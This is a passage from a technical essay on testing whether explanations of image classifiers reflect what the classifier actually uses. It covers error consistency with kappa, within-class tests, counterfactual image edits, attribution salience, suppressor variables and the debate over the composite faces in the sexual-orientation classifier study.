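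Another possible reason the grouped split lowered accuracy is that it leaves fewer fields to train on. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on SIPaKMeD by fixing the test set and the number of training crops, then separately varying the number of fields and the presence of siblings. Adding siblings of the test crops raised accuracy by 1.73 points, while training on 43% more fields made no difference. They didn't run this experiment on CRIC, so the much larger gap there is consistent with leakage but may have other causes.

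Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, put 21.8% of its attribution outside the cell whether or not the network had been trained on siblings, so an analyst inspecting the heatmaps would have had no reason to suspect the split. The safe course is to divide the data by the largest known unit, preferably the patient if the records allow it. SIPaKMeD and CRIC identify only fields and slides, so even the grouped split may have left some leakage.

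### Prediction without use

The cytology study also shows why a good held-out plot does not yet explain the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues write that probes show that information is available in a network, not that the network uses it. Simple probes could identify which field a crop came from about 100 times as often as guessing would. Removing 82% of this readable information from the networks' internal values hardly changed the accuracy gap between the two splits, even though the information had seemed the obvious route for the leak. Matching the colours of test cells to those of an unseen field did remove most of the leak in the SIPaKMeD experiment, so the networks probably relied on some aspect of each field's appearance that the probes had not captured.

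A held-out plot of the template has the same limit, because it shows that the score predicts the labels of new images, but not that the classifier uses the score. Colouring the held-out dots by the classifier's decision instead of by label makes the plot depend on the classifier, but changes it little if the classifier is accurate. With a classifier that is right 97% of the time, only three dots in a hundred would change colour.

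## Checking whether the picture follows the decision or only the label

The three dots for misclassified images are more useful to the analyst than the other 97, because the decision and the label are the same on every image the classifier gets right. On those images, a feature that tracks either one will match both. If a feature matches the decision only because both follow the label, the match will still pass tests with shuffled labels and held-out images. To detect this, the analyst has to look at the classifier's errors, or at differences among images of the same class.

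### How much a match is worth

A match is evidence that the classifier uses the feature only if the match would be less likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(match | classifier uses the feature) / P(match | classifier ignores it).

A ratio of 1 means the match is not evidence. If the classifier and the feature both predict the label well, both probabilities are high and the ratio is close to 1.

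To put numbers on this, the analyst can turn the feature into a guess at the class by choosing a cut-off. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on held-out images and q the feature's. If nothing but the label connects them, they are both right with probability pq and both wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With only two classes, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

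If each is 90% accurate, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A plot in which 82% of the dots have the expected colour may look convincing, but a classifier that ignored the feature would produce it too.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to compare the errors of image networks with each other and with those of people, and called the result error consistency. The same calculation works with a feature in place of one network. The table shows three possible results for 1,000 held-out images when the feature and the classifier are each 90% accurate.

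| | Linked only by the label | 83% agreement | 94% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 815 | 870 |
| Only the classifier wrong | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| Only the feature wrong | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

At 83% agreement, the feature shares only 15 of the classifier's 100 errors, when chance would give about ten. At 94%, it shares 70. The first result suggests that the feature mostly follows the label, and the second that it follows the classifier's decisions, but few people would notice the difference between 83% and 94% in a plot of 1,000 dots.

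Suppose the analyst is deciding between the first and last columns. When the classifier is right about an image, the feature is also right 97% of the time in the last column and 90% in the first, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 1.07. When the classifier is wrong, the feature makes the same mistake 70% of the time in the last column and 10% in the first, a ratio of 7. One shared error is therefore as strong evidence for the last column as about 27 shared successes.

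*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing any explanation against explicit alternatives, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. For the template plot, the relevant alternative is a classifier that has the same accuracy but ignores the template score.

Even a high kappa does not prove that the classifier decides by this feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, and give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same list. A low kappa shows that the classifier does not decide by this feature alone, but the feature could still be one of many that it combines.

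### Uncertainty and unequal accuracy

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the kappa of two equally accurate classifiers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, mistakes included, while answering the rest independently. A kappa of 0.67 is what the analyst would see if the classifier copied the feature's answer on two thirds of the images.

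They also show how to attach a margin of error to kappa. The analyst draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa. After doing this many times, the analyst reports the range containing the middle 95% of the values. For the two examples, the ranges are roughly −0.02 to 0.13 and 0.59 to 0.75. The first range includes zero, so the 15 shared errors could easily be chance.

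Published comparisons have often left this out. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study of 52 networks and found that its main result, that people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble networks' errors, held up. But the ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's range overlapped with its neighbours'.

Kappa is hard to interpret when the feature and the classifier differ in accuracy. If the feature is 80% accurate and the classifier 95%, they can agree on at most 85% of images, and chance agreement is 77%. Kappa then cannot exceed 0.35, even if the feature is wrong on every image that the classifier gets wrong. An analyst who reports a kappa of 0.30 here should also report the maximum.

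The feature and the classifier can also agree more often because one class is harder to classify than the other. Suppose that both are 99% accurate on threes and 81% accurate on eights, perhaps because eights vary more, and that their errors within each class are unrelated. They are still both wrong on about 18 of every 1,000 images and agree on 83.6%, more than in the first example. Computing chance agreement separately for each class removes this effect.

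### Plotting the errors

The simplest check is to mark the misclassified images in the plot. If the dot for an eight that was classified as a three lies among the threes, the feature followed the decision. If it lies among the other eights, the feature followed the label.

This check works only for images whose own labels did not affect their positions, which excludes the images used to build a supervised UMAP map, for instance. The analyst also needs enough errors. A classifier that is 97% accurate will typically make one or two errors on 50 held-out images and about 30 on 1,000.

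Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 images and a classifier with an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Many classifiers are much more accurate. At 99% accuracy, the analyst would need 10,000 held-out images to see 100 errors. Blurring the images or adding noise would produce more errors, but the classifier may rely on different cues when the usual ones are obscured.

### Hard images and wrong labels

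Two classifiers can make the same errors simply because some images are hard. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, studied this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained variants of one network, changing the architecture, training method, order of the data and so on. Kappa between the variants and the original was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and changing the architecture had about as little effect as allowing random variation in the hardware.

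Meding and colleagues then compared 11 networks of very different kinds. At least 10 of the networks were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. When they removed both groups of images, kappa fell sharply, in many cases to near zero. They conclude that the images caused most of the agreement. However, the removal itself causes some of the drop, because removing images on which two networks agree always lowers their kappa. They correctly point out that a pair could still have agreed on the remaining images, but this doesn't tell us how much of the drop to expect from the removal itself.

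An explanatory feature may also agree with a classifier because both make errors on the same difficult images. For example, the template and an unrelated network may both misclassify a badly smudged eight. On photographs like these, a kappa of 0.67 between feature and classifier would be no higher than the kappa between two separately trained networks. Difficulty is at least partly visible, since people shown two photographs could tell which one networks would classify more easily 81% of the time. An analyst could therefore ask people to rate the images for difficulty and compare only images with similar ratings.

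Wrong labels have a similar effect. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation images are mislabelled. If 20 of the 1,000 digits are mislabelled, and both feature and classifier recognise the true digit, the analyst will count up to 20 correct answers as shared errors, which alone could exceed the 15 in the first example. It helps to check each shared error before counting it.

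### Relating the scores within a class

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a class, and the scores vary even among correctly classified images. The analyst can therefore take only the threes and check whether those with a higher template score also get a higher score from the classifier, then do the same for the eights. This test uses every image, so it doesn't depend on a handful of errors.

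It is important to analyse each class separately. Suppose that the feature's scores and the classifier's scores each follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes, that each is 90% accurate, and that the two scores are unrelated within each class. Across all the images, the scores still have a correlation of 0.62, entirely because both depend on the label. To get a p-value for the relation within classes, the analyst can shuffle the feature's scores separately among the threes and among the eights.

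Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose this as a general method. They call a feature X relevant if X and the classifier's output P are still statistically dependent once the true class GT is held fixed. They argue that two dependent quantities must be linked causally, either directly or through a common cause. Holding the class fixed removes the common cause. P can't influence X, because the network computes P from an image that already has the feature, so X must influence P.

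The researchers demonstrate this on artificial images of a box or a cross with a little noise. Seven small patterns of two by three pixels occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart. The network had a single filter of the same size, so it could learn only one pattern, and the researchers could see which one it was. Across the whole data set, all seven patterns matched the network's output almost perfectly, with r² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) of about 0.98 or more. Within the classes, only the learned pattern was related to the output, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98. Kappa could not have been computed because the network made no errors on test images.

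The test would probably also have given the right answer for the red and green bars. The network ignored colour, so red and green horizontal bars would have received the same scores.

Results on photographs are harder to interpret. Reimers and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes two species of sparrow, which birdwatchers tell apart by yellow patches near the eyes and white markings on the throat. Within each species, they detected no relation between the network's output and the size or colour of these markings. They take this to mean that the network ignores the markings, but with only 120 images the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another case, the symmetry of a skin lesion was related to a network's score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not to its score for melanoma (p = 0.632). With two tests, a p-value of 0.022 is fairly weak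 evidence.

The larger difficulty is that the label is rarely the only common cause. Some people press hard when they write, which makes their threes both thicker and brighter. If the classifier responds to thickness, brightness will also be related to its score within the class of threes, although the classifier may not use brightness itself. Reimers and colleagues exclude this case by defining the competing features as independent of the one under test. That assumption was reasonable for the box and cross images, where the noise in each pixel was independent, but it generally isn't for photographs. A relation within classes therefore cannot be due to the shared label alone, but to separate brightness from thickness the analyst has to change one in the image while keeping the other fixed.

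### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Another check uses a second classifier that is as accurate as the first but cannot rely on the feature. If the plot matches both classifiers equally well, it does not explain either.

Colour matched the class for 90% of the bars, so a network that used only colour would be 90% accurate. Suppose the bars are blurred until a network that uses only orientation is also 90% accurate, with errors unrelated to colour. A plot of redness would match the first network's decisions on every image and the second's on 82%. An analyst who had only the second network might be pleased with 82%, but it is plainly poor compared with the first network's 100%.

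The analyst can train such a reference classifier on images chosen so that the feature has the same distribution in both classes and therefore doesn't help the network distinguish them. The reference classifier also helps account for hard images, because it should misclassify a smudged eight too. If the feature's kappa is 0.67 with the original classifier and 0.60 with the reference classifier, difficulty probably explains most of the overlap. However, balancing the feature may also balance correlated features, so the two networks can differ in more than their use of the intended cue.

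Reimers and colleagues used within-class tests to compare two networks that recognise 80 kinds of object in photographs. For the first network, an object's vertical position was related to the output for 51 kinds and its horizontal position for 10. For the second, the figures were 54 and 16. A designer who wants a network to ignore position might prefer the first, although the differences are small.

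### Building the picture from decisions

If the worry is that the picture follows the labels, one option is to average the images by the classifier's decisions instead. This is an improvement in one respect, because the picture would then change if the classifier behaved differently.

For an accurate classifier, though, the template would hardly change. At 99% accuracy, with errors equally common in both classes, about one image in a hundred moves from each average to the other. If those images are typical of their classes, the new averages are 0.99a + 0.01b and 0.99b + 0.01a, where a and b are the old ones. The new template is 0.98(a − b), which is the old template at slightly lower contrast. It will still show every difference between threes and eights, whether or not the classifier uses that difference.

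A template can also separate images largely because it was built from them. Suppose a classifier looks at one pixel, ignores the other 783, and labels 100 images of static as A or B. A template built from those labels separates the two groups by 5.8 standard deviations, barely more than the 5.6 that random groups would give. On new images of static, the same template separates the images the classifier calls A from those it calls B by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

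Here the template is more informative than the plot of scores, because the pixel the classifier uses stands out. Its weight is about 1.6, while the others have weights of about 0.2 in either direction by chance. This works because the pixels of static are unrelated to each other and to any label. In real images of digits, thousands of correlated differences between the classes would hide that pixel.

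A better picture uses the labels only to remove the differences between the classes. For pixel j, the analyst computes

wⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − average of pixel j in image i's class) × (fᵢ − average score in image i's class),

where fᵢ is the classifier's score for image i. The result shows where images that the classifier finds especially three-like differ from other images of the same class. It has the same limits as any within-class test, and it needs its own null pictures, which the analyst can make by shuffling the classifier's scores within each class.

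### Composite faces

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) contains a much-debated example of a picture built from decisions. Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on more than 35,000 photographs from a dating website, using the numbers that an existing face-recognition network produced for each face. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the classifier told them apart 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, it did so 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

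To show which features the classifier relied on, Kosinski and Wang separately averaged the faces it rated most likely to be gay and those it rated most likely to be straight. In *Author Note*, a later defence of the study, they say the composites show that gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They also mention differences in make-up, hair colour, clothing and baseball caps. They regard the composites as consistent with a theory that links sexual orientation to hormones before birth, but say this does not prove the theory.

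In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell interpret the same faces differently. They see glasses on the composite gay man and eyeshadow on the composite straight woman. They also suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Wang and Kosinski attributed these same differences to the shape of the face. The composites are about equally likely under either explanation, so they can't be used to choose between the two.

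The critics also surveyed 8,000 Americans. Using only answers about eyeshadow, they could guess which of two women was a lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, on topics such as make-up, hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71% from one photograph. Grooming and lifestyle could therefore account for the classifier's accuracy with women, but the survey doesn't show that they do, because it measured how well the answers predict the label and did not test the classifier. The essay's summary goes further than this evidence when it attributes the obvious differences to culture and not facial structure. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more broadly that such studies strip the context from a social phenomenon.

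Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. This is their best argument, since an outline doesn't show eyeshadow. But camera angle can change an outline, and the full classifier may not use a feature even if it predicts the label. They also point to heatmaps in which the classifier relied on the face and not the background. This rules out the background, but not glasses, make-up or beards, which are also on the face.

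Wang and Kosinski also argue that the underlying network had learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, which should make it rely on fixed features. The critics cite an experiment by Tom White, who used the same network's output to tell happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy and to identify right-facing heads without error. Wang and Kosinski's classifier could therefore have used expression and pose, though the experiment does not show whether it did.

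Finally, Kosinski and Wang cite an external test on Facebook photographs and two replications. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, reached accuracies of 68% for men and 77% for women on 20,910 new photographs. The other replication is *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), whose title refers to how people present themselves. These results make it unlikely that the accuracy was a fluke of one data set, but they provide little evidence about which cues produced it. Kosinski and Wang's claim that the threat to privacy remains even if all the differences come from grooming is better supported, because it requires only that the classifier predict orientation. To show that it does so from the shape of the face, they would need evidence about which cues it uses. A first step would be the within-class test of whether, among straight women, the classifier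 rated those without eyeshadow as more likely to be lesbian.

### Separation and accuracy

Some research does connect the separation in a plot to a classifier's performance. In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) studied flat maps of high-dimensional data, using four data sets and three types of classifier. They found that a map's structure often predicts well how accurate a classifier can be on the original features, and that areas where classes mix often show where errors will occur.

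Rauber and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that accuracy correlates with the silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer points lie to their own class than to the nearest other class. They consider this number too coarse. If people write sevens in two styles, with and without a crossbar, the sevens may form two compact groups far apart. The coefficient can then be low even though no seven lies near any other digit.

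These findings give analysts a good reason to draw such maps before they choose features or decide whether a classification task is feasible, but they don't make a map an explanation of a particular classifier. Rauber and colleagues want designers to consult the map before they build the whole system. A map drawn at that stage is the same for every classifier someone might later train on the data, including two that reach the same accuracy using different cues.

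## Changing the image to see whether the decision changes

If two classifiers reach the same accuracy using different cues, changing one of those cues will usually affect them differently. The most direct test of whether a classifier uses a feature is therefore to change that feature in held-out images, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and record any change in the classifier's score.

In an invented example, a photographer's logo appears in 80% of the dog pictures in a data set and 20% of the cat pictures, and two classifiers are each 90% accurate. Subtracting the average cat picture from the average dog picture shows the logo clearly, but the resulting image is the same for both classifiers because it depends only on the pictures and their labels. An analyst then pastes the logo into 500 held-out cat pictures that lack it and that both classifiers classify as cats. The first classifier's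 answer changes to "dog" for 5 of them (1%) and the second's for 300 (60%). A scrambled logo, with the same pixels in a different order, changes 4 and 10 answers respectively. So the second classifier relies heavily on the logo, and the test gives no evidence that the first uses it.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case much like this. In a standard set of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small text tag naming their source. A deep network and an older type of classifier, called a Fisher vector model, both had excellent test accuracy. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" decisions but barely changed the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse, which shows that the tag can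 decide the answer, though one picture can't show how often it does.

To measure the size of the effect, Goyal and colleagues define it for a feature C that is either present or absent:

effect of C = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ],

the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. If the logo raised the "dog" score by 0.3 in half of the images and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the effect would be zero. It is safer to report the average size of the change and the share of changed decisions as well. The analyst should also use the score before the classifier converts it to a probability. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but on the original scale it is a drop from 6.9 to 4.6.

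### Adding, removing or swapping

The analyst can add a feature to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, or swap it for the version typical of another class. These edits test slightly different things, and a long dispute about texture shows how much the choice of edit can matter.

Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, classified these images mostly by texture, while people classified them mostly by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the added texture brought colours and bits of outline with it and covered the background as well as the object. They also argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous, even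 if the network relies on other cues in ordinary images.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They first checked the edits on 800 photographs. By their measure, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. ResNet-50, a standard network, kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after shuffling, whereas people kept 76% after shuffling.

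Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. But the shuffle also creates sharp borders between pieces, which ordinary photographs don't contain, and these borders could account for part of the drop. The same architecture with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, which could mean that it depends less on local shape or that it handles unusual images better.

### How large a change, and compared with what

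For the template of threes and eights, the edit adds c·u to an image, where u is the template scaled to length 1. This raises the image's score, measured with u, by exactly c. A reasonable first choice for c is the average score of the held-out threes minus that of the held-out eights. The analyst can then try smaller and larger values that keep the edited image's score within the range of real images.

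A control edit adds c·v, where v also has length 1 but is at right angles to u, so it changes the pixels by the same total amount without changing the template score. Random static is too weak a control. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has only 1/√784, or about 4%, of the largest possible effect for an edit of that size, and almost any smooth pattern resembling a digit would have a larger effect. A template built from shuffled labels is a fairer control because it consists of the same sorts of strokes. The analyst can make 100 of these, remove from each any part that changes the real template's score, and check whether the real edit has a larger effect than every one of them.

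Even a large effect would show only that the classifier responds to at least one of the many differences between the classes. Adding enough of the template to an eight fades the strokes that close its left side, and at some point a person would call it a three. A classifier that classifies digits well should then change its decision too.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) call a feature task-relevant if changing it can change the correct label. They call it spurious if changing it never changes the correct label but, for some images, shifts the classifier's score by more than a chosen threshold. To test a classifier that detects glasses, they altered one setting at a time in a network that generates faces. Changing the eyebrows, the expression or the sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes changed its answer, although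 the presence of glasses stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues first searched for the settings to which the classifier was most sensitive, then changed each in the direction that reduced the classifier's confidence. This finds faults efficiently, but any control has to go through the same search, because the largest of a thousand random effects will also look impressive.

### Keeping the edited image realistic

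A classifier may change its decision because the edited image is unlike its training images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed this by blacking out small squares in photographs. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first. The new predictions were often "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suggests that the model was responding to the pattern of black squares. Removing the regions that a popular attribution method rated most important changed the predictions about as often as removing random regions.

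An analyst who blacked out only the suspected feature would have seen many decisions change and might have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on that feature. Blacking out random regions of the same size would have shown that hiding other parts of the image also changed decisions. Vision transformers are networks that process an image as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them. The transformer's decisions mostly stayed the same, even with large parts of the image missing.

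Correlated features cause a subtler version of this problem. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) discusses a common test for tabular data that shuffles one column among the rows and measures the loss of accuracy. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them are unreliable. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such tests flawed for this reason and propose three methods that reduce or eliminate the impossible combinations. Brightening a stroke in a digit without thickening it could cause the same problem. If thin, bright strokes are rare in the data, the analyst can brighten the stroke only slightly while keeping the image similar to the data, and the effect of such a small change may be hard to detect.

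Generative networks can produce more natural edits than cutting and pasting, but they may change more than the analyst intended. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on street scenes may add cars whenever it adds a bicycle, because the two often appear together. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) lists four checks on edited images: the intended attribute has changed, other attributes have not, the images resemble real ones, and setting an attribute to the value it already has changes nothing. The last check also provides a control, because passing an image through the editor without changing the feature shows how far editing alone moves the classifier's score. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a check on location. When an editor replaces seagulls with pigeons, for example, colour, edges and structure should change enough where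 the birds are and very little elsewhere.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. They describe an image by thousands of components and change one at a time, keeping it within its range in real data. They count a decision as changed only if the edit demonstrably changed both the intended component and the original classifier's output.

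They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The component that dominated the data set, "trains", gave no information about the decision. Editing another component, "tracks", changed the decision in 40 verified cases. Comparing images before and after the edit showed that the name was slightly wrong, because the component represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Retraining the classifier with such edits raised its accuracy, averaged over images of each class with and without this view, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

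### Watermarks that every method highlights

Planting a feature gives the analyst more control than editing an existing one, because the analyst decides before training how the planted feature relates to the class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether attributions show what a network has learned.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark near the top of the picture appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it carried no information about class. The third had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC on test images of each kind.

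| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-linked watermarks | Tested with class-independent watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Class-independent | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell by 0.13 when it no longer indicated the class. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three tests.

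Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. Deconvolution passes the network's output backwards to the pixels. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP combine the sensitivity of the output to each pixel with the pixel's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), used here in two variants, divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer. The measure was

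RIW = average attribution per watermark pixel / average attribution per pixel in the whole image,

ignoring whether attributions were positive or negative. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average. The next table gives the values for watermarked images, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows involve no network at all: one applies a simple edge-detection filter and the other treats a pixel's brightness as its importance.

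| Method | Trained with class-linked watermarks | Trained with class-independent watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been class-linked in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. That small difference was in the expected direction and far too consistent to be chance, but it would be little help to someone looking at a heatmap.

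Clark and colleagues conclude that salience drives the attributions. A structure is salient if it stands out by brightness or contrast, and informative if it helps to guess the class. Their best evidence comes from repeating the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were as accurate as before, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area. The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why such a thing can happen. With zero as the reference value, it gives pixel j the attribution

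xⱼ × (average sensitivity of the output to pixel j between an all-zero image and this one),

so a pixel with the value 0 gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, probably because they respond more to edges.

A second experiment altered the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness again varied with how light the test image was. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change only in networks for which lightness had indicated the class.

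The watermark affected even networks trained without it. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when it appeared on half of the test images. The high values for these networks are therefore not necessarily errors, because the watermark may have influenced the output for the image being explained. However, an attribution to the watermark is not evidence that the network learned to associate watermarks with dogs, although most readers would interpret it that way.

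This matters for pictures built from labels, because analysts often average heatmaps by class. Suppose an analyst averaged Integrated Gradients heatmaps in this way for the class-linked test images. Based on the figures above, the watermark's average importance would be about 1.5 for dogs and 1.2 for cats in networks for which it had carried no class information, and about 1.7 and 1.3 in networks that had learned the shortcut. Either pair of heatmaps would suggest that the network recognises dogs by the watermark.

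For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP heatmaps to discover the source tag on the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues point out that such a heatmap might have highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. But the deep network's heatmap for the same kind of picture highlighted the horse and rider, so the tag's salience probably doesn't fully explain why the older model's heatmap highlighted it. Removing and adding the tag also changed the older model's decisions, so the claim that it used the tag doesn't depend on the heatmap.

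### Suppressor variables

An edit can also change a decision when the edited feature has no relation to the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with two inputs:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n.

Here z is the class, written as +1 or −1, and n is noise. The second input, x₂, is pure noise, but x₁ − x₂ = z, so a classifier that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. An input like x₂, which carries no class information by itself but helps remove noise from another input, is called a suppressor variable. In a photograph, a network might use a patch of background to estimate how strong the light was and correct the brightness of the object.

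In their more general version, the two inputs share only part of their noise. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the first input alone gives an accuracy of 87%, the second alone gives 50%, and the best combination gives 97%. That combination gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of about −1. Shuffling the first input among the images raises the squared error by 1.91, and shuffling the second raises it by 0.51, so a shuffling test shows that both inputs matter.

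The template would give the second input, the suppressor, a weight of zero because its average is the same in both classes, even though the classifier needs it to get from 87% to 97%. LDA would find the right weights because it corrects for correlated noise. A plot of class averages can therefore leave out inputs the classifier uses, as well as show inputs it ignores.

Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class, so they consider it a failing when an explanation credits a suppressor. Their requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that changing a suppressor may change a model's output but can have no effect on the real outcome. A doctor looking for signs of a disease would be misled by an explanation that credits one. But the suppressor is a correct answer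 to the question of what the classifier depends on. An analyst can report both whether editing the feature changes the score and whether the feature differs between the classes.

Researchers have built benchmarks for this problem from artificial data in which they know which inputs are informative. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did so for linear problems and found that many popular methods performed poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the idea to 64-by-64-pixel images of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel next to a block could help a network subtract the noise on the block. In most cases, the smoothing made the 16 attribution methods less accurate. In two of the harder tasks, one where the blocks moved and rotated and one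 where the class depended on a combination of both shapes, a plain edge filter did better than nearly all of them.

These benchmarks mark every attribution to the background as false, even if the network used those pixels as suppressors. They show that one cannot read class information from a heatmap, but they don't measure how often a heatmap misrepresents what the network used.

### When the decision stays the same

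A classifier may use a cue even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, because another cue may be enough on its own. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" if it finds either a horse's outline or a source tag. In a picture with both, removing only the tag or hiding only the outline doesn't change the answer, so two separate tests would suggest that the classifier uses neither. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes the same problem inside networks, where other parts can compensate for one that researchers have disabled.

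Adding the cue works in this case, because putting the tag on a car would make the classifier label it a horse. Adding fails if the classifier needs both cues, because a tag on a car would then leave the answer unchanged, while removing the tag from a horse would change it. It is therefore best to make four versions of each image, with both cues, only the first, only the second, and neither.

Goyal and colleagues' test on the red and green bars was stronger than a removal test because they also turned green vertical bars red. A network that answered "horizontal" for any bar that was horizontal or red would have changed its answer for those bars from "vertical" to "horizontal".

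Redundancy also helps to explain the disagreement about texture. ResNet-50's 80% accuracy after smoothing shows that it can usually classify images with less texture, but it may still use texture when it is there. The images with swapped textures tested which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. A network could well follow texture in a conflict and still not need much of it when the shape is intact.

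Each additional cue doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten cues would take 1,024 versions of each image. The visualisation built from class labels can help the analyst choose which combinations to try first. Cues that appear together in it are the most likely to substitute for each other, because a network trained on those labels could have learned either.

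## Masks and heatmaps that reveal the class by their shape

Analysts can also explain a classifier with a separate picture for each image. A mask shows a few pixels and hides the rest, and a heatmap colours each pixel by its attribution. Unlike a plot of scores, these pictures can reveal the class through the choice of pixels alone. An encoding mask is a selection of pixels whose shape or position reveals the class, independently of the pixel values it shows.

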